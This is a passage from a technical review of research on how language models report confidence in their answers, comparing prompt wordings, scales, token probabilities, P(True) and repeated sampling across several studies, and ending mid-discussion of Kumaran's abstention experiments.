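None of the format experiments scored the confidence field. Other experiments kept the questions fixed and varied the wording of the confidence request, the scale, the number of guesses the model makes, and whether the prompt presents the answer as the model's own. Changing the request can bring the reported confidence much closer to the model's real accuracy, which improves calibration. It usually improves discrimination less, so wrong answers still get confidence numbers close to those of right ones.

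### The methods of 2023

Two papers from 2023 introduced most of the requests that researchers still use. In one, *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues put short factual questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 70B. Their basic prompt asked for the model's best guess and "the probability that it is correct (0.0 to 1.0)" in a single reply. In a two-step version, the model gave its guess first and the probability in its next message. Another version asked for two or four guesses, each with a probability, and the researchers scored the guess with the highest probability. They took this idea from psychology research showing that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives.

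They also let the model choose a phrase from a list that ran from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". They converted each phrase to a number using either a survey of 123 people or the model's accuracy when it chose that phrase on a separate set of graded questions. The table shows the ECE of GPT-3.5 on trivia, science exam questions (SciQ) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

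| Request | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guess, one step | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| One guess, two steps | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Four guesses, one step | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Four guesses, two steps | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Phrase, values from the survey | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Phrase, values from graded answers | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.45 |

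Asking for four guesses worked much better than asking for one on the two harder question sets. Asking for confidence in phrases worked about as well as asking for numbers. The best results with phrases required graded answers, so they reflect a later correction as well as a better request. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the guess barely changed the two-step results.

Tian and colleagues judged the written numbers against the baseline in the last row. For this baseline, they used agreement among repeated answers in place of token probabilities, which most of these services did not release. All the one-step requests beat the baseline, and the paper's optimistic title is based on that result.

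In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and Llama 2 70B on eight question sets that included arithmetic, law and business ethics. Their basic prompt asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, with no explanation. The models mostly gave confidence scores that were multiples of five between 80 and 100. Average ECE ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4, and average AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.63, so even GPT-4's scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones only somewhat better than chance.

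The researchers also tried "self-probing", in which they gave the model the question and its answer in a new chat and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In another method, they asked for a confidence for each step of the model's reasoning and multiplied these together. Ten steps at 95% each would give about 60%, so adding steps lowers the result even if the model hasn't detected a mistake. No request was best on every question set, but self-probing helped GPT-4 most consistently, and asking for several guesses helped GPT-3.5 most.

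The results for GPT-3.5, averaged over the five sets on which Xiong and colleagues compared these requests, show how calibration can improve without discrimination.

| Request | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Step-by-step reasoning first | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Several guesses with probabilities | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Reasoning made more answers correct while confidence stayed as high as before, so the gap between accuracy and confidence narrowed. In one extreme case, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning solved 93.6% of the school math problems in GSM8K and gave every answer a confidence of 100. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its confidence scores could not be used to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

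### Why the two verdicts differ

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. When GPT-3.5 gave a single guess and its confidence in one reply, its ECE was 0.07 to 0.39 in Tian and colleagues' study and 0.22 to 0.47 in Xiong and colleagues' study, leaving out GSM8K. Tian and colleagues asked whether written confidence was better than agreement among repeated answers, while Xiong and colleagues asked whether it was good enough to rely on, and also measured AUROC. Xiong and colleagues' test sets included math problems that the basic prompt made the models answer without working, which lowered accuracy but not confidence. Small differences in ECE between the papers mean little, because the definition in *Just Ask for Calibration* refers to squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, while the standard definition uses absolute gaps.

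Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, tested the two basic prompts and 15 others on 11 models and ten question sets. The prompt that asked for a "best guess" and a probability produced better-calibrated numbers than the one that asked for an answer and a confidence, especially in large models.

The best way to request confidence depended on model size. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, asking for the probability that the answer was correct instead of a confidence score helped most. Solved examples and requests for several guesses made their confidence estimates worse. Larger models did best with a prompt that combined the probability wording, a reminder to consider sources of uncertainty, and five examples. With this prompt, their expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.07.

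That prompt isn't zero-shot, and its examples are odd. One answers a question about Europe's largest silk producer with "Environment of Italy" and gives it a probability of 0.89. A model can hardly learn when to be confident from such examples. It more likely learns that numbers such as 0.08 and 0.24 are acceptable.

Larger models were better calibrated overall, but mainly because they got more answers right. Their confidence fell only a little and stayed high on the hardest question sets, where average accuracy was about 50%.

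### The scale and its round numbers

Models newer than those of 2023 still tend to write a few high, round numbers. Dai and Wang asked six newer models to give their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 on 1,000 MMLU questions, the 1,319 GSM8K test problems and 817 TruthfulQA questions. The last column of the table shows how often each model was right when it wrote its most common number.

| Model | Most common number | Share of replies | Share of the top three numbers | Accuracy at the most common number |
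|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 85% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 78% | 79% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 89% | 83% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 82% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 92% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 90% | 71% |

The models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible confidence values. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated about two-thirds of its answers as certain, and a fifth of those were wrong.

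Dai and Wang then changed the range but kept the labels at its ends. Unusual ranges weakened the preference for round numbers without removing it. On a scale from 0 to 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's replies were still multiples of five, down from 94% on the usual scale but far above the 20% or so that an even spread would give. A scale from 3 to 38 reduced the share to 58%, but 9% of GPT-5.2's numbers and 21% of Qwen3-30B's then fell clearly outside the permitted range.

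The tendency to report confidence in multiples of five seems to come from the number tokens themselves. In two open models, multiples of five held over 90% of the probability among the most likely tokens at the point where the model writes its confidence. Sampling tokens more randomly reduced the tendency only slightly. At the most random setting tested, 88% of GPT-5.2's confidence numbers on the usual scale were still multiples of five.

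Models that rarely report confidence below 60 did not spread their answers out when given a scale from 60 to 100. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's replies covered about 12 points on the usual scale but only about 3 on the 60-to-100 scale, and its ECE doubled from 0.08 to 0.16.

The experiment led to a recommendation to use a scale from 0 to 20. The next table shows the experiment's main measure, the metacognitive efficiency ratio. The average includes a seventh model, Llama 3 8B.

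| Scale | GPT-5.2 | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 0 to 20 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 0 to 50 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.92 | 0.76 |

All seven models scored highest on the 0–20 scale. The gain over the usual scale was small for GPT-5.2 but statistically significant for every model. On the 60–100 scale, GPT-5.2's ratio fell to 0.69.

### What the efficiency ratio measures

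The ratio comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell two things apart, such as a faint tone and silence. Let $H$ be the share of tones that a listener reports hearing and $F$ the share of silences in which the listener also reports one. The listener's sensitivity is

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who reports 80% of the tones and 30% of the silences has a $d'$ of 0.84 + 0.52, or about 1.37. Someone who is guessing has a $d'$ of zero.

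A second measure, meta-$d'$, describes how well the listener's confidence separates right from wrong reports. It is the value of $d'$ that would produce this separation if the listener used all the available information to judge confidence. The efficiency ratio is meta-$d'$ divided by $d'$. A ratio of 1 means the confidence reflects all the information that went into the decision, and a lower ratio means some of that information was lost.

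Dai and Wang use a simpler calculation. They count a number as high confidence if it lies above a cutoff, set at 90% or 95% of the scale. Their meta-$d'$ is then

$$\Phi^{-1}(H_2) - \Phi^{-1}(F_2),$$

where $H_2$ is the share of correct answers with high confidence and $F_2$ the share of wrong ones. But they define $d'$ by the same expression, again with the confidence numbers, only at a different cutoff. Their ratio therefore compares the confidence with itself. It does not compare it with the model's performance on the questions, so a ratio of 0.95 cannot mean that GPT-5.2's confidence captured 95% of the available information.

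For Llama 4 Scout, the ratio meta-$d'$/$d'$ rose from 0.76 to 0.83 on the 0–20 scale, but meta-$d'$ rose only from 1.52 to 1.55. Most of the apparent gain must have come from a smaller $d'$, even though the model's accuracy stayed the same.

The fixed cutoffs cause another problem because they fall between different numbers on each scale. With a cutoff at 90%, a reply of 95 counts as high confidence on the scale from 0 to 100 but as low on the scale from 60 to 100, where it is only 87.5% of the way up. On the scale from 0 to 10, only a 10 counts as high. A model that kept writing the same few numbers could therefore get a different score on each scale without judging its answers any better or worse. AUROC would have avoided this because it needs no cutoff, but the paper reports it only for the usual scale.

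ECE for GPT-5.2 on MMLU also improved with the 0–20 scale, from 0.082 to 0.054, when calculated with bins of equal width. With bins that each held the same number of answers, it went from 0.051 to 0.048, so nearly all of the improvement came from the binning.

Some answers may also have been graded incorrectly. GPT-5.2's reported accuracy on GSM8K was 78%, lower than the 93.6% that Xiong and colleagues recorded for GPT-4 in 2023. If the scoring program marked correct answers as wrong, every measure of confidence on that set is inaccurate.

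The older study also found the clustering on round numbers, which doesn't depend on any of these calculations. The advantage of the 0–20 scale depends on them and may largely be an artifact.

### The model's own answer and the user's

A confidence request usually follows an answer the model has just given. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether this inflates the confidence the model reports. They used six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

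The first experiment separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat template by measuring token probabilities on MMLU. Average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.06 in the base models, 0.19 in the chat models without the template and 0.22 in the chat models with it. Post-training, which can reward confident replies regardless of correctness, therefore caused most of the increase in error, and the template added a little.

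In the main experiment, the models rated all four options of each question, one at a time. In one condition, the option appeared in an assistant message, as if the model had chosen it, and the user then asked how confident the model was "that your answer is correct". In the other, the user's message contained both the question and the option, and asked about "the answer". The table shows average ECE for confidence measured as P(True), as a percentage and as a phrase from "very low" to "very high".

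| Condition | P(True) | Percentage | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Chat model, no template | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Chat model, assistant's answer | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Chat model, user's answer | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.24 |

The models were more confident in the same option when it appeared as their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with a percentage and 27 with phrases. This is the opposite of sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with the user. The difference varied widely between models; with percentages, it was 35 points in Qwen3 30B and less than 2 in Llama 3.1 70B. In a smaller test with GPT-5.2, it was 11.

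The ECE figures exaggerate the practical benefit. Only one option in four is correct, so a well-calibrated model would average 25% confidence over all the options, and anything that lowers confidence brings these models closer to that. The options a model would pick are right far more often, about 73% of the time for these six models, and lowering confidence by 18 points could make the models underconfident on those options. However, the effect also appeared in tests with a single answer per question, on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without options, where presenting the answer as the user's lowered average confidence by 8 to 17 points and ECE by 0.06 to 0.15.

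Two details of the design leave some doubt about the cause. The prompts differed both in who gave the answer and in the wording, "your answer" or "the answer". The percentages were not quite what a user would have seen, because the researchers corrected for each model's preference for certain numbers before choosing the most likely number.

Still, the result fits the older findings. Self-probing in a new chat, which also hides that the answer is the model's own, was the most reliable request for GPT-4. The two-step request leaves the guess in the conversation as an assistant message, and GPT-3.5's confidence numbers were worse calibrated with it than with the one-step request.

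### Rewording the prompt and changing the answer

A useful confidence number should change when the answer changes, but not when only the wording does. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) bases three measures on this principle and applies them to ten sources of confidence in 11 models, including GPT-4o. The tests used 1,000 questions from each of four sets of short factual questions.

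To measure robustness, they asked each question with ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and measured how much confidence varied among answers with the same meaning. To measure stability and sensitivity, they kept the prompt fixed, drew ten answers with some randomness and grouped them by meaning. Stability is high if confidence hardly varies within the largest group. Sensitivity is how much more confidence differs between the largest and smallest groups than within the largest. The table shows averages over the models on SciQ and PopQA.

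| Source of confidence | Question set | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written number | SciQ | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Written number | PopQA | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| P(True) | SciQ | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| P(True) | PopQA | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |

The models' written confidence was steady, but a model that writes 95 every time would have perfect robustness and stability and zero sensitivity. When the models gave a different answer to the same question, their written confidence changed by only a few points, while P(True) changed more.

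Sensitivity can be low even when the confidence numbers are reasonable. If all ten answers to a question mean the same thing, the formula gives that question a zero, and two different wrong answers may both deserve low confidence. A high value doesn't prove good judgment either, since random numbers scored 0.18 in a simulation by Xia and colleagues. But the comparison between P(True) and the written numbers is fair because both were tested on the same questions.

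The same simulation included a hypothetical confidence score based only on each question's true difficulty, regardless of the answer given. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, so confidence can score well on the usual measures by reflecting only question difficulty. Putting the confidence field last lets the model judge its particular answer, but the low sensitivity suggests that models make little use of this opportunity. Finlay and colleagues argue that developers should use different training targets for confidence given before the reasoning and confidence given after the answer.

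The high robustness is compatible with the large effects of wording in other studies, because Xia and colleagues changed only the instruction to answer the question, while Yang and colleagues changed the request for confidence itself.

### Reasoning before the number

In 2023, step-by-step reasoning did little to improve models' stated confidence beyond making more answers correct. Reasoning models seem to benefit more. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six open reasoning models with chat models from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Both kinds received the same prompt, which told them to solve the question, reason about their confidence, and then choose one of ten bands, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)".

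The reasoning model did better on all three metrics (ECE, Brier score and AUROC) in 33 of 36 comparisons. This count may be unreliable because the published tables list identical figures for two reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, on every question set. One of the rows is probably a copying error. The next table therefore uses another pair, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and a reasoning model trained from the same base model on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

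| Question set | Brier, chat | Brier, reasoning | AUROC, chat | AUROC, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| NonambigQA | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| SuperGPQA, math | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| SuperGPQA, other | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| MMLU-Pro, math | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| MMLU-Pro, other | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

ECE was 0.13 for the chat model and 0.04 for the reasoning model on TriviaQA, and 0.30 and 0.20 on NonambigQA. The two models had similar accuracy on these sets, which test factual knowledge, so better answers can't explain the difference. The chat model put more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers in the top two confidence bands. The reasoning model used a wider range, though it rarely went below 55%. AUROC was only 0.01 to 0.06 higher for the reasoning model across the six sets, so calibration again improved more than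 discrimination.

To look for the cause, Yoon and colleagues also cut the reasoning short at various points and asked for a confidence number there. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on, but the chat models' did not. Removing the passages where a model explored alternatives or backtracked made calibration worse. Chat models' calibration improved when the prompt contained examples of this kind of reasoning.

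Telling a model to think about its confidence helped much less. The benefit seems to come from considering other answers. This could also explain why asking for several guesses worked in 2023 when a plain request for reasoning did not, since a chat model's short explanation usually supports a single answer. However, the evidence comes from open models of one size, and larger commercial models may behave differently.

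### The confidence request, rewritten

For the time-zone question, these results suggest the following changes to the original prompt:

```
Answer the question below.

Question: Which country has the most time zones, counting
its overseas territories?

Reason step by step. Before you settle on an answer, consider
at least one other country that could be correct.

Then give your best answer and the probability that it is
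correct.

Write the probability as a whole number from 0 to 100, where
0 means certainly wrong and 100 means certainly correct.

Reply only with a JSON object in this form:
{"analysis": "<your reasoning>",
 "answer": "<name of the country>",
 "confidence": <whole number from 0 to 100>}
```

| Choice | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Consider another answer | Several guesses helped larger models in the studies by Tian, Xiong and Yang and their colleagues | Fairly strong, but indirect |
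| Reason before giving the number | Yoon and colleagues found better calibration in reasoning models; the results for older chat models are mixed | Mainly one study |
| Ask for a probability | Yang and colleagues found that it helped small models most and was part of the best prompt for large ones | One broad study |
| Keep the scale from 0 to 100 | Dai and Wang prefer 0 to 20, but their measure is doubtful | One study, against this choice |
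| Label the ends as certainly wrong and certainly correct | The labels match the scoring formulas | No direct test |

The evidence for the line about another country is indirect, because the three studies asked for several guesses with a probability for each, while this prompt asks for alternatives only in the reasoning. A developer could follow the studies more closely by adding a second answer and its probability to the schema. Leaving the line out would be safer with a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters, since asking such models for several guesses made their stated confidence worse.

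The old prompt asked the model to reason "briefly". The new one does not, because the reasoning models' calibration kept improving as they reasoned for longer. The new prompt also does not tell the model to avoid round numbers. Such an instruction might change 95 to 93 or 96, but nothing in these experiments suggests that those numbers would better separate right answers from wrong ones.

A developer who can afford a second call could ask for the confidence in a new conversation:

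```
Question: Which country has the most time zones, counting
its overseas territories?

Proposed answer: France

What is the probability that the proposed answer is correct?
Reply only with a whole number from 0 to 100.
```

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues provide most of the support for this, and the older self-probing results provide some. Besides its cost, the second call has the disadvantage of leaving out the reasoning behind the answer, so the model can't distinguish a careful count of territories from a lucky guess. Including the reasoning would fix this, but it might also bias the model toward rating the answer as correct. With a few hundred graded questions, a developer can compare the two confidence scores by AUROC and keep the second call only if its score ranks the answers better.

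## Self-reports compared with probabilities, repeated answers and internal states

A developer who doubts the confidence number a model writes can get one in other ways. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) summarizes their work as finding that this probability was fairly well calibrated for large models on many tasks. Later researchers have mostly asked which source of confidence is best. Their answers depend heavily on how they measured each source, and recent experiments suggest that the sources don't all measure the same thing.

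### Computing the alternatives

Token probability is simplest when the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. The researcher reads off the probability the model gave that letter. For an answer of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, multiplying them would penalize long answers, so researchers often take the geometric mean:

$$c = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n)^{1/n}.$$

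Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 have a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.6.

These values are often too extreme, but a researcher with graded answers can correct them by dividing the log probabilities by a constant, called the temperature. Kumaran and colleagues used a temperature of 4.1 in their abstention experiments with GPT-4o. That temperature would turn a 99–1 split between two options into about 75–25.

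Token probability reflects the wording of an answer as well as its content. If a model would write "France" half the time and "the French Republic" the other half, neither answer gets more than 0.5, although the model always names the same country. A reasoning model has usually settled on an answer by the end of a long stretch of reasoning, so the final token has a probability near 1 whether or not the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) therefore cut the reasoning off at 95% of its length and read the probabilities there. On one hard question set, this was too early for Gemini 3 Flash, and AUROC was about 0.52. Reading the probabilities after the full reasoning raised it only to 0.58.

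P(True) needs a second call, in which the model judges its answer. Tran has the model choose between A (true) and B (false), then divides the probability of A by the sum of the probabilities of A and B. If A has a probability of 0.6 and B 0.2, P(True) is 0.75. Researchers without access to token probabilities can ask the model to write the probability instead, but the result is then another self-report. In either case, the model relies on the same knowledge it used to produce the answer.

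Sample agreement is the share of repeated answers that match the first, and measuring it requires only the model's text output. With three repeats, the only possible values are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so many answers get the same score. Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* that more repeats give finer values but take more computation. The method also needs a rule for deciding when two answers match.

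| Source | Access needed | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported confidence | Text | One or two |
| Token probability | Token probabilities | One |
| P(True) | Token probabilities, or text if the model writes the number | Two |
| Sample agreement | Text | One plus the number of repeats |

Boubnovski Martell and colleagues combined self-reported confidence with two other signals on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6: a judge model's estimate of whether a set of candidate answers included the right one, and how close in meaning the end of the reasoning was to each candidate. The self-report added information beyond these two signals in only 6 of 18 settings.

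### The text before the answer

A token's probability depends on all the text before it, so the same answer can have several token probabilities. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested how much this affects comparisons with self-reports. They paired five open chat models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, with four sets of short questions, for 20 settings. Each model gave an answer and a probability in response to Tian and colleagues' one-guess prompt.

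Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the self-report and the verdict fixed and changed only the text before the answer. They computed the answer's token probability once after the bare question followed by "Answer:" and once after the full prompt, which had produced the answer and also asked for a probability.

| Source of confidence | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, bare question | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
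| Token probability, original prompt | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Self-report | – | 0.43 | 0.70 |

The average ECE is the same after the bare question and the original prompt because large changes in opposite directions cancel out. For a model that is right 30% of the time, a mean confidence of 0.15 is 15 points too low, and one of 0.73 is 43 points too high. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the same confidences are 55 points too low and 3 points too high. The bare question therefore tended to give better calibration where accuracy was low, and the original prompt where it was high.

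In a typical setting, the choice of text mattered about as much as the choice between self-report and token probability. With the bare question, the ECEs of the two signals differed by 0.304 on average. Changing the text moved this gap by an average of 0.287 and reversed which signal had the lower ECE in 8 of the 20 settings. Which signal had the higher AUROC also changed clearly in eight settings, so the new text must have changed which answers ranked highest.

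A ranking such as "token probabilities beat self-reports" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies where the researcher read the probabilities. Kim and Kang found that earlier researchers had read them after different prompts and that some had not reported which text they used. Because of such differences, two studies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model and answers even if neither contained a mistake.

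However, the bare question is an extreme baseline. The model had answered a prompt that asked for a short guess, and without that instruction it might have started with a full sentence. When Kim and Kang instead used a baseline prompt that asked only for a short guess, switching to the original prompt moved the ECE gap by 0.113 and the AUROC gap by 0.050, with no clear reversals. For a model that scores its own answers, they recommend measuring the answer's probability under the prompt that produced it, since a developer would use the probability there.

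### Confidence in supplied answers

Kim and Kang also tested what affects the self-reported probability. They placed an answer of their choice after the word "Guess:" and let the model write only the probability. The models gave answers taken from unrelated questions an average probability of 0.18, so they could give low numbers to absurd answers.

The self-reports were much worse at distinguishing right answers from plausible wrong ones. On average, the right answer got only 0.056 more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. The right answer got higher confidence in 32% of pairs, the wrong answer in 22%, and the rest were ties. Counting ties as half, as AUROC does, gives 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. When the models rated their own answers to different questions, the self-reports had an AUROC of 0.70, but much of that may have come from telling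 easy questions from hard ones.

Spelling mattered more than correctness in this test. TriviaQA lists several acceptable forms of each answer, and confidence was 0.114 higher for the main form than for the first alternative, although both were correct. The main form was also much closer to how the models themselves wrote the answer.

When a model had answered a question wrongly, it gave its own answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the right answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had found that models are more confident in answers presented as their own. Here the prompt did not identify the answer's author, so the higher confidence may simply reflect what the model has learned.

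### A comparison on medical questions

The choice of text matters less for ranking when the answer is a letter. In a multiple-choice version of their test, Kim and Kang found that this choice changed the AUROC gap by only 0.043 on average and never changed which method had the higher AUROC. This makes the result in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) more dependable as a ranking.

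Nine models were asked 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam and had to answer each in a fixed sentence giving a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. The token probability of the letter came from the same reply.

| Model | AUROC, self-report | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
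| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Token probability ranked the answers better than self-reported confidence did for all nine models. GPT-4o's answers above the best cutoff for token probability were right 98% of the time, and those below it 66%. With the best cutoff for self-reports, the figures were 95% and 79%. Bentegeac and colleagues chose the cutoffs on the same questions, so they would probably work slightly less well on new ones.

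GPT-4o's Brier scores were much closer, at 0.09 for token probability and 0.10 for self-reports. Token probability's advantage also shrank for small models in another language. On questions from mainland China, its AUROC was only 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

These models, all released in 2024 or earlier, answered without reasoning first, which favors token probability as a measure of confidence. Bentegeac and colleagues left out Claude and Gemini because those services did not supply token probabilities at the time. A developer using a service without token probabilities has to choose between self-reports and repeated calls.

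### Repeated answers with the same mistake

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues compared those options in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (September 2026). They tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 TriviaQA questions. Each model returned its answer and confidence in one JSON reply, as in the time-zone prompt. They asked for P(True) as a written number in a second call, and repeated the question in three more calls.

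| Source of confidence | DeepSeek, AUROC | DeepSeek, Brier | Sonnet, AUROC | Sonnet, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the JSON reply | 0.956 | 0.04 | 0.937 | 0.05 |
| P(True), written | 0.920 | 0.13 | 0.959 | 0.06 |
| Agreement of three repeats | 0.765 | 0.06 | 0.790 | 0.15 |

The AUROC values of 0.956 and 0.937 are far higher than those in most of the other studies, but they are based on very few mistakes. After removing one disputed question, Meyer and colleagues had 99 left. DeepSeek got nine wrong and Sonnet got eight wrong. Each of DeepSeek's errors therefore accounts for a ninth of its AUROC. If one error ranked below all the correct answers had ranked above them instead, the score would have dropped from 0.956 to about 0.85. The study also had no condition with prose replies, so it can't show whether JSON affects the confidence number.

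Grading errors also affected the results. The scoring program had marked some correct answers wrong, such as "Hazell" for "James Hazell". Meyer and colleagues checked every answer marked wrong and corrected four marks for DeepSeek and three for Sonnet. When a correct answer given with high confidence is marked wrong, it looks like overconfidence. They don't report a similar check of answers marked right, so some wrong answers could still be counted as correct.

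All three repeats agreed with the original answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, so sample agreement gave these wrong answers full confidence. Repeating a question can reveal that a model is guessing, because guesses vary, but it cannot reveal a wrong answer that the model gives consistently. With so few errors, the exact share of errors with unanimous repeats is uncertain.

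### Signals that diverge in conversation

Tran studied how several confidence signals change when the user sends a follow-up message. The main results come from Qwen2.5-7B, which initially answered 59.5% of 200 TriviaQA questions correctly. One follow-up message asked the model to answer again. Others challenged its answer and offered either a plausible wrong answer or the right one. The table shows the accuracy after each message and the average change in three signals.

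| Follow-up | Accuracy | Self-report | Token probability | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer again | 57.0% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.01 |
| Challenge with a wrong answer | 44.5% | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.26 |
| Challenge with the right answer | 84.5% | −0.15 | +0.09 | 0.00 |

When the user suggested the right answer, accuracy rose by 25 points while self-reported confidence fell. When the user only repeated the question, self-reported confidence also fell but token probability rose, perhaps because an answer is easier to predict when it already appears in the conversation. If all three signals were estimates of one belief, they should have moved in the same direction.

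The conversation also changed how the signals ranked. Before the follow-up, the self-report had an AUROC of 0.56, and token probability and P(True) both had 0.85. After a challenge with a wrong answer, the self-report rose to 0.73 and token probability fell to 0.63, while P(True) stayed almost the same at 0.86.

Most of this analysis was exploratory, and the results supported neither of the two hypotheses Tran had registered in advance. Self-reported confidence fell steadily only in Qwen2.5-7B, and it rose in Phi-4. The signals also disagreed in the other models, but not in the same pattern.

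Asking again rarely corrected a mistake. Of 81 answers that were still wrong after the model was asked again once, it had corrected two by the fifth turn. Asking in a new chat corrected none, but this is weaker evidence because the model always chose its most likely token, so it should mostly have repeated its first answer. Giving the model the right answer corrected at least 75%.

### Standing by an answer and being right

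Kumaran's study offers one account of what the self-report measures, if it isn't simply the chance of being correct. In the first of its two stages, the model answers a question. In a separate call, it then sees that answer and rates how likely it is to be correct, either with one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or with a number from 0 to 100. The prompts in this stage don't mention a later decision.

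In the second stage, a new call shows the model the question and its previous answer and asks whether to give that answer to the user or abstain. The standard prompt urges caution and warns that some questions have no correct option. Kumaran could then compare how well the confidence from the first stage predicted two things, the decision and the correctness of the answer:

$$\text{gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{decision}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}.$$

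Four models without reasoning (GPT-4o, Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and Qwen3 235B) answered multiple-choice versions of SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro. Confidence reported in phrases had an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.65 for correctness, but it predicted the decision better. Over the eight combinations of model and question set, the median gap between predicting the decision and predicting correctness was 0.13 for phrases and 0.20 for numbers. Token probability, corrected with graded answers, predicted both about equally well, with a median gap of 0.02.

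The pattern remained when Kumaran removed the call for caution from the prompt. It also appeared in four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash, each tested on up to four question sets of varying difficulty. Their self-reports predicted the decision better than they predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median gap of 0.16. In these models, token probability was no longer clearly the better guide to correctness, as self-reports beat it in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran had both.

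### Could a simple threshold explain the gap?

A model with perfectly calibrated confidence could produce the same gap. Suppose it gives half its answers a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.6, and keeps an answer whenever its confidence is above 0.75. Its confidence then predicts the decision with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.70, because some answers at 0.9 are wrong and many at 0.6 are right. The gap of 0.30 is larger than any that Kumaran found for the models without reasoning.

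Kumaran recognized this problem and tried to distinguish between two accounts. In the threshold account, the self-report is a noisy estimate of correctness, and the model abstains when that estimate falls below a cutoff. In the rival account, the self-report also reflects a readiness to commit that is unrelated to correctness. To test them, Kumaran used token probability as a stand-in for the evidence of correctness and isolated the part of each self-report that it did not predict. Kumaran argued that if this remainder is only noise, it should predict neither correctness nor whether the model abstains.

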